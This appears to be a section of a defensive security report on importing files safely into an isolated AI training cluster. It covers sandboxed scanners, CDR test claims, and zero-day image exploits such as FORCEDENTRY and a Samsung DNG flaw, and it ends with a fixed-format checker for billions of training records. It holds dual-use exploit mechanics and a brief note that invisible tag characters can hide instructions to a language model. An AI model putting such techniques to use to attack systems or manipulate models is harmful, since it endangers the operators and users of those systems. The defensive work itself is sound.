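New malware definitions don't fix vulnerabilities in the scanning engine. Microsoft typically updates Defender's definitions three times a day but its engine only once a month, unless there is an urgent need. Staff who bring updates to an offline kiosk therefore have to include new engine versions as well as new definitions.

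How long a fix takes to arrive also depends on where the software comes from. ClamAV released its July fixes on July 1, and Ubuntu's *[USN-8517-1] ClamAV vulnerabilities* announced repaired packages the same month. Fedora, another version of Linux, took longer. *CVE-2026-20215 clamav* (Balasubramanian, 2026), the ticket for one of the flaws, lists the fix as version 1.4.6, which ClamAV didn't release until August 7. The ticket stayed open until August 12.

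The number of patches is growing too. *Update Windows* (Arntz, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 1,413 flaws in October 2026. Cisco (2026) links changes in how it announces flaws to the use of AI to find them faster. A kiosk with a minimal operating system needs fewer of these patches, so staff can install the rest sooner.

Patches can cause new faults. Windows Central's *Microsoft Defender is crashing on some PCs, but there is a fix* reports one such case, caused by a Defender update. The usual test on the spare kiosk should catch most of these problems. If a serious flaw becomes public before a fix is available, the operator can suspend imports of the affected format.

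Switching off parsers for formats that nobody imports also has little downside. Of the 24 ClamAV flaws, 18 were in code for formats or data that the sample allowlist for an AI cluster doesn't include, such as Windows installers, packed Windows programs, help files and email. The other six were in code for ZIP archives, PDFs, older Office files and log messages.

Even if the type check refuses those formats, a polyglot could still reach the unpacker for PESpin, because ClamAV does its own type detection and also looks for files inside other files. Operators can use ClamAV's ScanPE setting to turn off the special processing of Windows programs, including the unpackers responsible for six of the 24 flaws. ClamAV would then miss some packed Windows malware, but a site that refuses all Windows programs loses little. Operators who build their own converter can compile FFmpeg with only the decoders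 they need.

These changes reduce the number of flaws an attacker can use, but they don't limit the damage from an exploit delivered in a permitted format, such as one for the ZIP flaws of August.

### Containing a checker after a takeover

A kiosk's scanning engine doesn't need administrator rights and can run under its own account with read-only access to one folder. Cisco gave the July ClamAV flaws a severity score of 7.5 on Windows, where its products run the scanner with high privilege, and 5.3 on Linux and Mac, where they don't. A successful attack can freeze the whole computer on Windows, but stops only the scanning on the other systems.

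Low privilege helps less at a kiosk, because an attacker benefits from controlling the scanner's verdict. A hijacked engine can mark a malicious file as clean without any special rights, and a hijacked converter can write anything into the file it is rebuilding. Low privilege still stops both from changing other programs or other accounts' files, unless the attacker has a second exploit for the operating system.

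A disposable virtual machine gives stronger protection. The kiosk starts one from a clean image, gives it a file, collects the result and deletes the machine. An attacker who takes over the engine controls a virtual machine that exists for only a few seconds. To affect later files or the kiosk, the attacker also has to break out of the virtual machine, which usually takes a separate and rarer exploit.

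Starting a new machine for every file takes time. If each start takes two seconds, a delivery of 40,000 files needs about 22 hours of starting time, or 67 minutes with twenty machines running side by side. Checking 500 files on each machine cuts the total starting time to less than three minutes, but a malicious file can then alter the results for any of the other 499. Each batch should contain files from only one supplier, so that a malicious file can't alter the results for another supplier's files.

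The virtual machine should have no network connection, so that an exploit can't download more programs or receive instructions from the attacker. Barracuda's intruders relied on connections that an email gateway needs. The disk-filling attack on Defender needed a file server or cloud service, which a scanner without a network couldn't contact. An exploit that contains all the necessary instructions can still approve a malicious file or alter other files in the batch.

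Writing parsers in a memory-safe language, such as Rust or Go, prevents most exploits of memory errors. If a file would make the parser write outside its reserved memory, the program stops instead of overwriting other data. Using such a language would have removed most of the danger from at least 15 of the 24 ClamAV flaws. ClamAV's parser for ALZ archives is written in Rust, and the flaw in it could abort the scanner or bypass a limit but apparently could not corrupt memory.

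ClamAV also had a flaw at the boundary between its Rust and C code. The Rust code passed log messages to the C code, which carried out any formatting commands in them. Text from a malicious file could therefore make the scanner leak or corrupt memory. The flaw affected only scanners with debug logging turned on (gHale, 2026, *Cisco Fixes Antimalware Toolkit*).

Memory-safe code doesn't prevent logic errors. A program in any language can pass a file name to the operating system as part of a command, as Barracuda's module did. Rewriting a parser also takes a lot of work, and buyers of a closed antivirus engine can't do it. The effort is most worthwhile for the image decoders and archive unpackers that an operator chooses or writes for the import route.

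### Limiting what can leave the checker

The strongest protection is to let the result leave the checking machine only through a channel so simple that another program can completely check everything sent through it. The receiving program should run on a separate computer that never parses the original files and is the only one with the signing key.

For a scanner, the result can be a single byte:

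```
controller:
    keep the original file
    start a virtual machine with a read-only copy
    wait up to 60 seconds for one byte
    delete the virtual machine
    if the byte is 0: record "nothing found"
    if the byte is 1: record "malicious" and quarantine
    anything else, or no byte: quarantine
```

The controller passes on its own copy of the file, so a hijacked scanner can't change it. If each file has its own virtual machine, the attacker can only make one engine return a false verdict on the malicious file, and any of the other engines can still flag it. If the engine also returns the name of the malware, the controller should accept only a short string of letters and digits, because an attacker may be able to influence that name.

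A converter has to return content, so its output can't be limited to a single byte. It can instead return the content in a simple format that a second component checks, as in the NCSC's pattern and Dangerzone's pixel pages. A hijacked converter can still alter the content, but an exploit can't easily get past the check to the protected side. If each file gets its own virtual machine, a hijacked converter can alter only the file that carried the exploit.

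This arrangement costs the most because the operator has to write and maintain the controller, the verifier, and the simple format for each type of content. It also requires more hardware. A small site could start with scanners that return one byte, which takes much less work than building a safe converter for every document format.

### Signs of a hijacked checker

The Barracuda intruders went unnoticed for about seven months, until unusual network traffic revealed them. A checking machine with no network connection produces no such traffic, so its operator has to look for other signs of intrusion.

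Crashes are the most common sign of an attack on the kiosk. An exploit often fails when the software version differs from the one its author tested, so the kiosk should log every crash and timeout and keep the file for a specialist to examine. It shouldn't retry the file automatically, because that gives an unreliable exploit more chances to work. Most crashes will come from damaged files, but several from one supplier in the same week deserve attention.

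The host can also monitor what happens inside the virtual machine. A PDF parser doesn't need to open a command window or look for a network card, so the host can raise an alarm if it does. The alarm is useful even if the attack fails, and it should produce few false positives because the same few programs run every time.

Operators can mix known malicious test files into ordinary batches at irregular intervals. If an engine marks one of them as clean, it is either broken or compromised. This detects an intruder who suppresses every alarm, but not one who hides only a single file. The test files must never reach the clean drive, so the controller needs a list of them, which the scanner must not be able to read.

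Altered content is harder to notice. One test is to convert a sample of files again, each in its own virtual machine, and compare the results with the original output. The same tool should produce the same text or pixels regardless of which files it handled before, so a difference suggests that one file affected another. This test won't reveal an exploit that changes only the file it came in, because the exploit will run again during the second conversion. A different converter may not have the same flaw, so comparing its text, page counts and important figures with the first converter's output can expose such changes.

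If any of these signs turns out to come from a real takeover, staff should stop imports and list everything the affected machine has approved since it was last known to be clean. They should isolate any of those files already inside the network, because rechecking may take days. They can then recheck the saved originals on rebuilt machines.

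## What the tests show, and the record against zero-day exploits

Few buyers can read a CDR product's source code, so most rely on published tests. The main results range from 93% to 100%, but the tests mostly measure how well a product removes known malware or forbidden content, which may not include a zero-day exploit.

### CISA's email pilots

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two pilots on email attachments and presented them in 2023. CISA sells no CDR product, so it is a more neutral source than the vendors. TechTarget's *CISA aims to reduce email threats with serial CDR prototype* (2023) lists the tools. CISA scored the files with a static scanner from ReversingLabs, which examines files without running them, and with CrowdStrike's sandbox. It then passed the files through CDR products from Glasswall, OPSWAT and PuriFile in series, and scored the results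 with the same scanner and sandbox.

The 2019 pilot covered more than 28,000 files and cut their "risk content" by 93%. The 2021 pilot covered email to university students and employees. CISA found risk indicators in 6% of the students' files and 7.9% of the employees', and reported a 98% reduction.

The 98% comes from the static scanner alone. Avigdor's *Insights from CISA's Study on CDR* reports a reduction of only 52% to 74% for the sandbox, depending on the file type. Sasa Software's *New study from CISA* also attributes the 98% to the static scanner. Sasa and Avigdor's employer, Votiro, both sell CDR, so neither had an obvious reason to understate the results. The abstract of CISA's talk, *Wanna Get Malware Out of Emails?* (2023), gives a range of 74% to 98%, which probably combines the sandbox's best figure with the static scanner's.

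If the scores counted files, for every 1,000 files the sandbox flagged before rebuilding, it still flagged 260 to 480 afterwards. Some of those may have been false alarms, since a sandbox can flag harmless behavior, but the published summaries don't show how many.

"Risk content" also differs from malware. Thomas Ruoff of CISA explained that CDR removes whatever breaks a system's policy, without necessarily determining whether it is malicious. A tool's score can improve when it removes a finance department's harmless macro, but may not fall when it leaves an exploit inside a permitted picture. The reduction in successful attacks could be higher or much lower than 98%.

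The headline figures also don't show what one product achieves by itself. Ruoff said that CDR products work well alone and better in series. Avigdor doubts that a series works better and compares it to washing the same laundry twice. Products with different lists of permitted elements could still catch different things, although each pass may remove some formatting. A series of CDR products also adds less danger than a row of antivirus engines, because only the first product reads the sender's original bytes. To reach the next product, an attacker has to take over the first or find an exploit that the first copies into its output.

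The people who sent the malicious attachments had no reason to know about CISA's prototype, so the pilots provide little evidence about attackers who prepare for a particular product.

### Why a vanished alarm proves little

CISA compared alarms before and after rebuilding, and vendors do the same. OPSWAT once published a report on real documents, with antivirus results for each one before and after its software disarmed it. The 100% result for the academic JPEG system is based on the same comparison.

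Suppose a scanner flags 60 of 1,000 documents before a tool rebuilds them and only one afterward, a 98% reduction. If three of the other 940 documents contain exploits that no engine recognizes, they set off no alarm before or after rebuilding. The score is therefore 98% whether the tool removed all three exploits or copied them into the new files.

Even with known malware, altering a file can change a scanner's verdict without changing the danger. Rebuilding a PDF renumbers and recompresses its objects, so a signature may no longer match even if the tool has copied a malicious font that still works. *Easy to Fool?* (2019) measured how changes meant to hide the malware in PDFs affect scanners. Most of these changes sometimes made a scanner flag a malicious PDF that it had previously missed.

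A much better test is to open the original and the rebuilt file in a program that has the flaw and see whether the exploit still works.

### Three perfect scores for OPSWAT

Three laboratories have given OPSWAT's Deep CDR a score of 100%. SE Labs' *Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)* (2023) describes targeted attacks that testers hid in office documents, web pages and archives. According to OPSWAT (2024), the files also included images and Windows shortcuts, and opening them would have given the testers remote access to the victim's computer. SE Labs scored how well the product removed threats and how well it preserved useful content. Remote access is a sound criterion because testers know whether they gained it. OPSWAT submitted the product for testing, but its announcement and SE Labs' summary page don't state who paid for the test.

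SecureIQLab's *2024 Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR) Validation Report* (2024) is weaker evidence. It reports 100% in each of twelve categories, from PDFs to deeply nested files, but not how many samples each contained. SecureIQLab doesn't state who paid for this test either. It says a failure "can only be determined within the context of policy", so a product that lets a signed macro through passes if its settings allow signed macros.

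Some of SecureIQLab's entries are also hard to interpret. The report marks exploits as not applicable to both Excel formats, although attackers have used flaws in Excel's parser. It rates malicious zip bombs as 100% usable after sanitization, without explaining what "usable" means for such a file.

The newest result is from AV-Comparatives. OPSWAT (2026) announced in September that its product had passed all of the more than 300 test cases, in about 50 formats, "under the tested configuration". The cases included macros, embedded programs, nested archives, AI-assisted malware and zero-day exploits. OPSWAT doesn't explain how the laboratory obtained exploits for flaws without a fix, so "zero-day" may just mean new samples. OPSWAT says in *Prevention-First File Security* that AV-Comparatives designed the method itself, but doesn't say in either account who paid for the test.

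If a product passes all *n* cases, and the cases are a random sample of the attacks it will meet, its true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> with 95% confidence. For 300 cases, that limit is about 1%. But 300 cases spread evenly over 50 formats give only six per format, and for six cases the limit is about 39%. The product supports more than 200 file types, so the test left out most of them.

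A larger collection of samples doesn't solve the problem. The British vendor Deep Secure tested its own product on more than 30 million samples. Nobody has anything like 30 million zero-day exploits, so nearly all of those files must have used known methods, and many must have used the same few.

None of the published test descriptions mentions a tester who studied the product's parsers and then built files to defeat them. SecureIQLab, for example, describes collecting and vetting malware samples. Work by Google Project Zero (2026), a team that looks for zero-day flaws, suggests what a skilled attacker could do. After the team had prepared for about three weeks, one of its researchers found an exploitable flaw in Dolby's audio decoder in less than two days. The team had looked at other audio decoders with mixed results, so two days isn't typical, but an intelligence service could easily spend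 a month on such work.

*On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files*, by the Oak Ridge researchers who built ImSan, recommends testing commercial CDR tools against polyglots and researching ways around CDR. Buyers could also ask for more open testing. AMTSO's *AVLab Cybersecurity Foundation Advanced In-the-Wild Malware 2026 Test Series* (2026) documents an antivirus comparison whose test plan was public ten days before the start. Vendors could comment during set periods, and AMTSO, an association that sets standards for such tests, published reports on whether the laboratory had followed them.

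### How long zero-day exploits stay secret

Bilge and Dumitras (2013) summarize the classic measurement, from 2012, in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*. They had records of the programs downloaded on 11 million computers that ran Symantec's antivirus software. They started with publicly known flaws, found the malware that Symantec had linked to each one, and searched the records for the same files. A file that had appeared on a computer before the flaw became public was evidence of a zero-day attack.

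They found 18 such flaws from 2008 to 2011, including 11 not previously known to have been used as zero-days. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. The shortest, against a Windows audio decoder, lasted 19 days, and the longest, which used the Windows shortcut flaw known from Stuxnet, lasted 30 months. Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, which helps explain why they stayed secret.

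These durations are lower bounds, because the records began in February 2008 and some attacks may have started earlier. The method tracked only program files and missed an average of eight known zero-days a year, including some whose exploits weren't programs. That is a serious gap for an import route, where the exploit may be in a picture or a PDF. Even so, at least ten of the 18 flaws were in software that reads images, audio, video, PDFs or Excel files.

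An average of 312 days is much longer than the month an operator might hold back a dataset, so a carefully used zero-day will probably still look clean at the second scan.

In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google researchers Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a patch was public, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These totals include only attacks that were detected and disclosed, and the researchers did not measure how long each case lasted. Most of the flaws don't involve document or image files, and Google gives no separate count for those that do. About half of the 43 flaws in business products were in security and networking equipment. For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to companies that sell spyware than to traditional state espionage groups, so a buyer no longer needs its own team of experts to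 use such an exploit.

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the first exploitation now comes, on average, seven days before the patch is released. This figure can't be compared directly with the 312 days that Bilge and Dumitras measured, because they looked only at zero-day attacks, but it means that prompt patching often comes too late.

### Four exploits in image files

FORCEDENTRY, an exploit by the Israeli spyware company NSO Group, attacked iPhones through Apple's message service in 2021 without the victim having to tap anything. The phone received a PDF with the extension .gif, which contained a picture in JBIG2, an old format for compressing scanned pages. JBIG2 can combine areas of a picture with simple logical operations. A flaw in the decoder gave the exploit access to memory outside the picture's own space. The exploit then used more than 70,000 of these logical operations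 to build a small computer and ran the rest of the attack on it. Attackers had used FORCEDENTRY for at least seven months when Apple fixed the flaw in September 2021.

The 2023 WebP flaw was in libwebp, Google's library for the WebP image format. A WebP file contains tables that tell the decoder how to expand the compressed data. The library reserved enough memory for any valid table, but began filling that memory before it had finished checking that the table was valid. A malformed table could therefore overwrite other memory. Attackers used the flaw against iPhones, and it affected web browsers and many other programs that included the library.

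The Samsung exploit is the best documented of the four. Google Project Zero (2025) analyzed images uploaded to VirusTotal between July 2024 and February 2025. The files were DNGs, a format for unprocessed photographs, but their names ended in .jpg or .jpeg. Several names suggested that the files had arrived over WhatsApp. A Samsung service that scans the phone's pictures tried to read such a file as a JPEG, failed, and then tried its DNG decoder.

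A DNG can contain instructions for processing the picture, such as correcting lens distortion. Normal files have a handful, but the file that Google examined had more than 25,000 for a picture of 16 by 16 pixels. One type of instruction adds a number to every pixel in a chosen color layer. The picture had three layers, numbered 0 to 2, but the file specified layer 5,125, and Samsung's decoder didn't check that it existed. With two bytes per value, the decoder changed memory 5,125 × 2 = 10,250 bytes from the start of the picture. The attacker could choose the place and the number added, and used this to run a program that could read all the phone's pictures and videos.

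Samsung fixed the flaw in April 2025, nine months after the earliest date in the images' names, but Charrier and colleagues have not confirmed that attackers used it as a zero-day. They do count two similar DNG flaws as zero-days. Apple fixed the one in its software in August 2025. One part of the file declared two values for every pixel, but the compressed data contained only one, much like the photograph with the false width. *CVE-2025-21043* (2025) describes the other, a later Samsung flaw that again involved DNG's processing instructions. Samsung fixed it in September.

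The table shows how each check would probably have performed if these files had arrived at a kiosk before anyone knew of the flaws. Nobody ran this experiment, so all the entries are inferences from the structure of the files. The last two columns assume that the files do not compromise the rebuilding tool itself.

| Exploit | Signatures | Type check and format validation | Rebuilding in the same format | Conversion to pixels |
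|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORCEDENTRY | Miss | Stop it: a PDF named .gif | Stops it only if the tool decodes the picture instead of copying it | Stops it |
| WebP | Miss | Stop it only if the validator checks the compression tables | Stops it | Stops it |
| Samsung, fixed April 2025 | Miss | Stop it: a DNG named .jpeg | Stops it only if the tool leaves out the instructions | Stops it |
| Apple, fixed August 2025 | Miss | Stop it if the validator compares the two parts | Stops it if the tool compresses the pixels again | Stops it |

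Signatures miss all four exploits, although a heuristic might have flagged 25,000 instructions in a tiny picture. The type check does well partly because the attackers weren't trying to fool it. An attacker targeting a kiosk would have given the FORCEDENTRY file its proper extension, .pdf, and it would have passed. The DNG and WebP files would still have failed against an allowlist whose only image formats are PNG and JPEG.

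The effectiveness of format validation depends on how thoroughly the validator checks the file. More than 21,000 of the instructions in the Samsung file had a number that the DNG standard doesn't define. Under the standard, programs should skip such instructions if they are marked as optional, as these were, so a validator could accept them all. To reject the file, it would have to check the layer number instead.

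### The tool has to survive the file

Rebuilding a file protects the program that later opens it only if the rebuilding tool can parse the malicious structure without being compromised and doesn't copy it into the new file. The tool may have the same flaw as that program.

Pillow, the library behind ImSan, came with its own copy of libwebp, and its developers replaced the flawed version only after the WebP attacks had become public. Until then, an image sanitizer built on Pillow would have opened a malicious WebP file with the same code that the file attacked. Until 2022, Poppler, a PDF library used in many Linux programs, had a flaw similar to the one behind FORCEDENTRY.

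The exploits would probably not have taken over a Linux kiosk, because they relied on the memory layout of particular phones. The converter would more likely have crashed, and the kiosk would have quarantined the file. An attacker who knew which converter the kiosk used could have written a version for it.

Converters still have such flaws. Many applications use a program called Ghostscript to convert PDFs and similar files. The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps* (2026) reports that researchers demonstrated an attack in November 2026 in which a specially made file could escape Ghostscript's sandbox and run commands on the server. In August 2026, the makers of Next.js, a toolkit for building websites, fixed a critical flaw affecting sites that had turned on its optimization of images in AVIF, a compressed format. The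 flaw let attackers run code on the server without an account, according to The Hacker News' *Next.js Patches Critical AVIF and Windows Flaws Enabling Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). Optimizing an image means decoding and recompressing it, as a CDR tool also does.

### The dispute over CDR

In the image cases, conversion to pixels would have protected readers inside the network on the first day of each attack, without any knowledge of the flaws. Signatures and patches came months later. CDR also stops attackers from using most flaws in the programs that open files inside the isolated environment. There may be dozens of these programs, on machines that are hard to patch. The attacker instead needs a flaw in the converter, which the operator can run in a disposable virtual machine, update quickly and monitor.

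Critics reply that this only moves the dangerous parsing to another machine, and that the evidence for the new parser's quality comes mainly from the companies that sell it. Much of this software is closed source. A product that rebuilds Word files as Word files has to understand nearly everything Word does, so there is little reason to expect it to have fewer bugs than Word, which has had far more scrutiny. A buyer who trusts a score of 100% may also become slower to patch the programs inside the network. Staff who only need to read a document could instead open the original in a disposable virtual machine, without converting it.

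Which side is right depends on whether the operator can check the converter's output with something much simpler than the converter. The defenders have the better argument for pages of pixels, because a nine-line verifier can check them and an attacker who hijacks the converter can do little beyond falsifying the content. For a spreadsheet with formulas, the verifier has to be nearly as complicated as the converter, and the critics' doubts are justified until someone has tested the product against an attacker who knows it. A disposable virtual machine is a good alternative for a single reader, but it doesn't help when thousands of training machines have to read the file.

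### A test plan for buyers

A buyer can answer most of the open questions without having a zero-day exploit. The tests below use an isolated laboratory and the exact software version and settings that the kiosk will run. A specialist should handle the steps that involve exploits.

1. **Define success.** For each format, list the elements that may appear in the output. Anything else counts as a failure, even if no antivirus engine objects.
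2. **Run harmless files.** Send 1,000 ordinary files from regular suppliers through the product, and count those it refuses or damages.
3. **Plant markers.** Put a different harmless string in every place where a file can hold data. In a PDF this includes the metadata, an attachment, a script, a font, a picture's comment field, an unused object and the space after the end of the file. Decompress the output and search for the strings. Each one that survives marks a place where an exploit might survive too.
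4. **Replay old exploits.** Collect about 20 exploits for flaws that now have patches, and replace their payload with one that only creates an empty file. Open each original in an old, unpatched viewer to confirm that it works, then open the rebuilt version in the same viewer.
5. **Damage files at random.** Change a few bytes in several thousand files. The product should rebuild or quarantine each one, and never pass on the original.
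6. **Compare parsers.** Open the rebuilt files with several unrelated programs and collect the error messages, as Robinson did for PDFs from the internet. A product that writes clean files should cause few errors in any of them.
7. **Simulate a takeover.** Replace the converter with a test program that sends whatever an attacker might send, such as false lengths, extra bytes or the original file. The next component should block everything that breaks the format's rules.
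8. **Hire an informed attacker.** Give a skilled team the product, its manual and its settings for four to six weeks, and ask for a file that gets something forbidden through or takes over the converter.

The marker test is the most useful for the effort it takes. It needs no malware and takes a competent programmer a few days per format. It would catch an image cleaner that copies metadata or a PDF tool that copies fonts, either of which can pass a before-and-after scan perfectly. But testing with the old exploits is still necessary, because a marker in a font can disappear while the dangerous part of the font remains.

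The takeover test matters most to a laboratory that expects attacks from intelligence services, because its premise is that the attacker has a working zero-day. If the original file gets through, the product offers no protection against an attacker who has hijacked the converter, even if it scores well in other tests.

The informed attack costs the most and may need the vendor's permission, since many licenses forbid reverse engineering. If the vendor refuses, that is useful information for the buyer. If the team finds nothing in six weeks, another team may still succeed, but the buyer knows that the product withstood more effort than the Dolby decoder did.

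Buyers should repeat the cheaper tests after every update that changes a parser, and keep the test files secret from the vendor so that it can't tune the product to pass.

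## Checking billions of training files

A training corpus can hold 4 billion items, 100,000 times as many as the 40,000-file deliveries in the earlier examples. At that scale, even a low rate of false alarms becomes a serious problem.

### What a corpus consists of

Many text corpora start with data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly publishes copies of web pages. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes one crawl of 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. The pages total 360 TiB uncompressed (a TiB is about 1.1 terabytes), or roughly 185 kilobytes each.

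Common Crawl packs these 2.14 billion pages into 100,000 containers in the WARC format, which is designed for web archives. The compressed containers total 84.78 TiB, so a typical one holds about 21,400 pages in about 930 megabytes. An index lists the container, position and length of each page's data, so a program can read one page without unpacking the rest. Hugging Face hosts the index and a copy of the crawl. Common Crawl also publishes the text of the pages without their HTML, in another 100,000 files that total 5.84 TiB.

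A WARC file of this size expands to about 4 gigabytes. That is well within the kiosk's unpacking limits but too large for ClamAV, so the import route has to split the file and scan its pages one by one.

PDF collections are smaller but messier. Digital Corpora's *SAFEDOCS (CC-MAIN-2021-31-PDF-UNTRUNCATED)* describes 7.9 million distinct PDFs, nearly 8 terabytes, packed into 7,933 ZIP files of up to 1,000 each. A team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) assembled them for DARPA's SafeDocs program from addresses in a 2021 crawl. Common Crawl cut off files at one megabyte at the time, so the team had to download the longer PDFs again. JPL (2021) counted 1.9 million of these among 8.3 million PDFs, or 23%, but they made up about 86% of the data. A strict validator would have refused the incomplete copies in the original crawl.

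According to Digital Corpora's *Types of Common Crawl Data used*, some of the files aren't PDFs, because the team accepted anything that either the web server or Common Crawl's own detection had labeled a PDF. The team then added .pdf to every name, so a type check will find mismatches that have nothing to do with an attack. PDFs can also contain other files. Allison (2023), in *New large scale Common Crawl-based corpus focused on PDFs*, describes a separate metadata table with a row for each embedded file.

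Image collections can be larger still. LAION-5B, from 2022, lists 5.85 billion links to pictures with captions but doesn't include the pictures. People who download them usually pack several thousand into each archive. A picture may have changed since the list was compiled, and an attacker can replace one by buying the expired domain that hosted it. Video collections have fewer, much larger files. The Stack v2, a source code collection, covers more than three billion files in over 600 programming and markup languages.

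### What scanning would take

Suppose a laboratory wants to import five billion items, somewhat fewer than LAION-5B lists, and scan each with ten antivirus engines. If an engine takes 50 milliseconds per item, the work comes to

5,000,000,000 × 10 × 0.05 seconds = 2.5 billion seconds,

or about 694,000 core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core working for an hour). A cluster of 10,000 cores would finish in 69 hours. With five engines, the number recommended earlier as the upper limit for most import routes, it would take half as long.

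The table compares this with other checks. The first speed is Google's published figure for its file-type classifier, Magika, running on a laptop. The other speeds are assumptions.

| Task | Speed | Total work | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify file types | 1,000 items per second | 1,400 laptop-hours | 14 hours on 100 laptops |
| Scan with ten engines | 50 milliseconds per engine | 694,000 core-hours | 69 hours on 10,000 cores |
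| Run in a sandbox | 5 minutes per item | 417 million machine-hours | 4.8 years on 10,000 virtual machines |
| Review alarms on 0.2% of items | 2 minutes per alarm | 333,000 working hours | 3.7 years for 50 reviewers |

Scanning every file is feasible if the operators organize the storage and virtual machines sensibly, but sandboxing every file is not. At Common Crawl's average size, five billion items total about 925 terabytes. Storage that delivers 10 gigabytes per second can read that once in 26 hours. If each of the ten engines reads its own copy, the reading takes 257 hours, far longer than the scanning, so the system should read each item once and pass it to all the engines from memory.

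Starting a new virtual machine for every scan would multiply the work by about forty if each start takes two seconds. Scanning items in batches of 500 per machine reduces the extra time to 8%. At a kiosk, batching each supplier's files separately limits the damage from a malicious file. This doesn't help much with a web crawl, because the pages in one container can come from thousands of unrelated sites.

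People's time is the limiting resource. If the ten engines together flag 0.2% of harmless items, five billion items produce 10 million false alarms. That combined rate assumes each engine flags only about 0.02% on its own. At the 0.1% per engine used in the earlier examples, there would be about 50 million. Reviewing 10 million alarms at two minutes each takes 333,000 hours. If processor time costs 5 cents per core-hour and a reviewer costs $40 an hour, scanning costs about $35,000 and reviewing costs more than $13 million.

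A team of 20, each working through 30 alarms an hour for 150 hours a month, can handle 90,000 alarms a month. To stay within that limit, the engines together can flag only one harmless item in about 55,000. The kiosk test on a few thousand clean files is too small to show whether they meet this rate. To be 95% confident that they do, testers would need to scan about 170,000 clean items with no alarms.

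At an alarm rate of 0.2%, the average WARC file from the August crawl would produce 43 alarms. Blocking whole containers would therefore quarantine practically every WARC file, along with about 86% of the ZIP files in the PDF collection. The import route has to reject individual items instead and let the rest of the container continue.

### Why harmless text sets off scanners

Many of these alarms would come from material about malware. Public code repositories contain the source code of old worms, which students and defenders study. Security articles quote malicious scripts and print exploits as columns of hexadecimal numbers. Collections of detection rules contain the patterns that scanners search for. Many web pages that explain the EICAR test file also reproduce it, which is easy because the file is a short line of printable characters.

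Other alarms are correct but irrelevant. Web crawls collect hacked pages, some of which contain JavaScript that would attack a visitor's browser. An antivirus engine is right to flag these pages, but the script does no harm as training text unless somebody opens the original page in a browser.

The easiest response is to drop every flagged item without reviewing it. Losing 10 million of five billion items would barely shrink the corpus, but it would remove security articles and exploit code far more often than unrelated text such as recipes. That would be a problem for a developer who wants the model to help defenders. Reviewers could instead sort the alarms by signature and look at a few examples of each. If one signature keeps flagging ordinary articles, they can exempt plain text from it while still applying it to programs.

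Scanning the original PDFs and Office files still makes sense, because an exploit in one of them threatens the machines that extract the text. Scanning the extracted text again adds almost nothing except false alarms.

### Converting outside and checking at the boundary

Most training software needs only the words or pixels, not the original files, so the import route can apply the NCSC's division between transforming and verifying to the whole corpus. Machines outside the isolated environment open the containers, extract the text, filter it, remove duplicates and write the results in one very simple format. A small checker on a separate computer verifies every record and sends the accepted files in over a data diode.

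Removing markup also shrinks the import. Common Crawl's extracted text is about 7% the size of its compressed pages. A one-gigabyte-per-second link could carry the text in under two hours, while the full pages would take 26.

The format should be simpler than JSON Lines. A JSON record can contain the same field twice, and two parsers may then keep different values. A writer can also replace characters with numeric codes, which the checker has to decode before it can examine the text. Fixed fields avoid both problems. In the layout below, every number is a four-byte positive integer, and "source" is the number of an entry in a list the operators maintain.

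```
FILE    record_count, then the records
RECORD  length, source, date, then the text

if the file is larger than 1 GB: REJECT
read record_count
if record_count is 0 or above 100,000: REJECT
repeat record_count times:
    read length, source and date
    if length is 0 or above 1,000,000: REJECT
    if source is not on the approved list: REJECT
    if date is impossible or later than today: REJECT
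    read exactly length bytes
    if the data end early: REJECT
    if the bytes are not valid UTF-8: REJECT
    if any character is on the forbidden list: REJECT
if any bytes are left over: REJECT
release the file
```

UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, uses one to four bytes per character, and the first byte indicates how many follow. Some byte sequences fit this pattern but are invalid. For instance, a slash is the single byte 2F in hexadecimal, but a poorly written decoder also turns the two bytes C0 AF into a slash. An attacker can use the longer form to get a slash past a program that looks only for 2F. The checker needs a short table of permitted byte combinations to reject these sequences.

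The forbidden list should include all control codes except tabs and line breaks. It should also include characters that reverse the direction of displayed text, which can make a reviewer see different code from what the compiler processes, and invisible "tag" characters, which an attacker can use to hide instructions to a language model. But the list can't ban every invisible character, because ordinary Persian and Hindi text needs some of them.

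The converter removes forbidden characters and splits long books before it writes the records, so the checker rejects a file only if the converter is faulty or has been taken over. After a rejection, staff investigate the machine that wrote the file and convert the batch again on a fresh one. They don't have to judge whether a suspicious page is malicious.

It is also fast. If the extracted text averages 10 kilobytes per item, five billion items total 50 terabytes. A single core checking an assumed 200 megabytes per second would finish in about 69 hours. Ten antivirus engines would need 10,000 cores to finish in the same time.

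A laboratory can also convert the text to tokens outside the isolated network. Tokens are the numbered word fragments that a language model processes. The checker then only has to confirm that each number is in the model's vocabulary and refuse any reserved for control purposes, such as the marker that opens a user's turn. But researchers inside can't easily switch to a different tokenizer, and they have to turn the numbers back into text before they can search the data or improve the filters.

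Whichever format the laboratory chooses, the machines inside should have no software that can open HTML, PDF or Office files. Otherwise somebody will eventually open one that hasn't gone through the converter.

### Pictures as fixed records

The simplest image record contains raw pixels at one fixed size, so the training machines need no image decoder. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes up 786,432 bytes, and the checker only has to count them. Five billion such pictures take up 3.9 petabytes, which a link carrying 12.5 gigabytes per second would transfer in about three and a half days.

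Compressed pictures take up far less space, perhaps 60 kilobytes each, or 300 terabytes in total. But the training machines then need a decoder, and a hijacked converter could send that decoder an exploit. The checker can reduce this risk by accepting only one narrow kind of JPEG, with fixed dimensions, the standard compression tables and no metadata. A thorough check would also have to parse the compressed data to the end, which takes hundreds of lines of code instead of a dozen. For a laboratory that expects attacks from intelligence services, extra storage for uncompressed pictures is probably a better use of money than a more complicated checker.

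### What conversion does to the model

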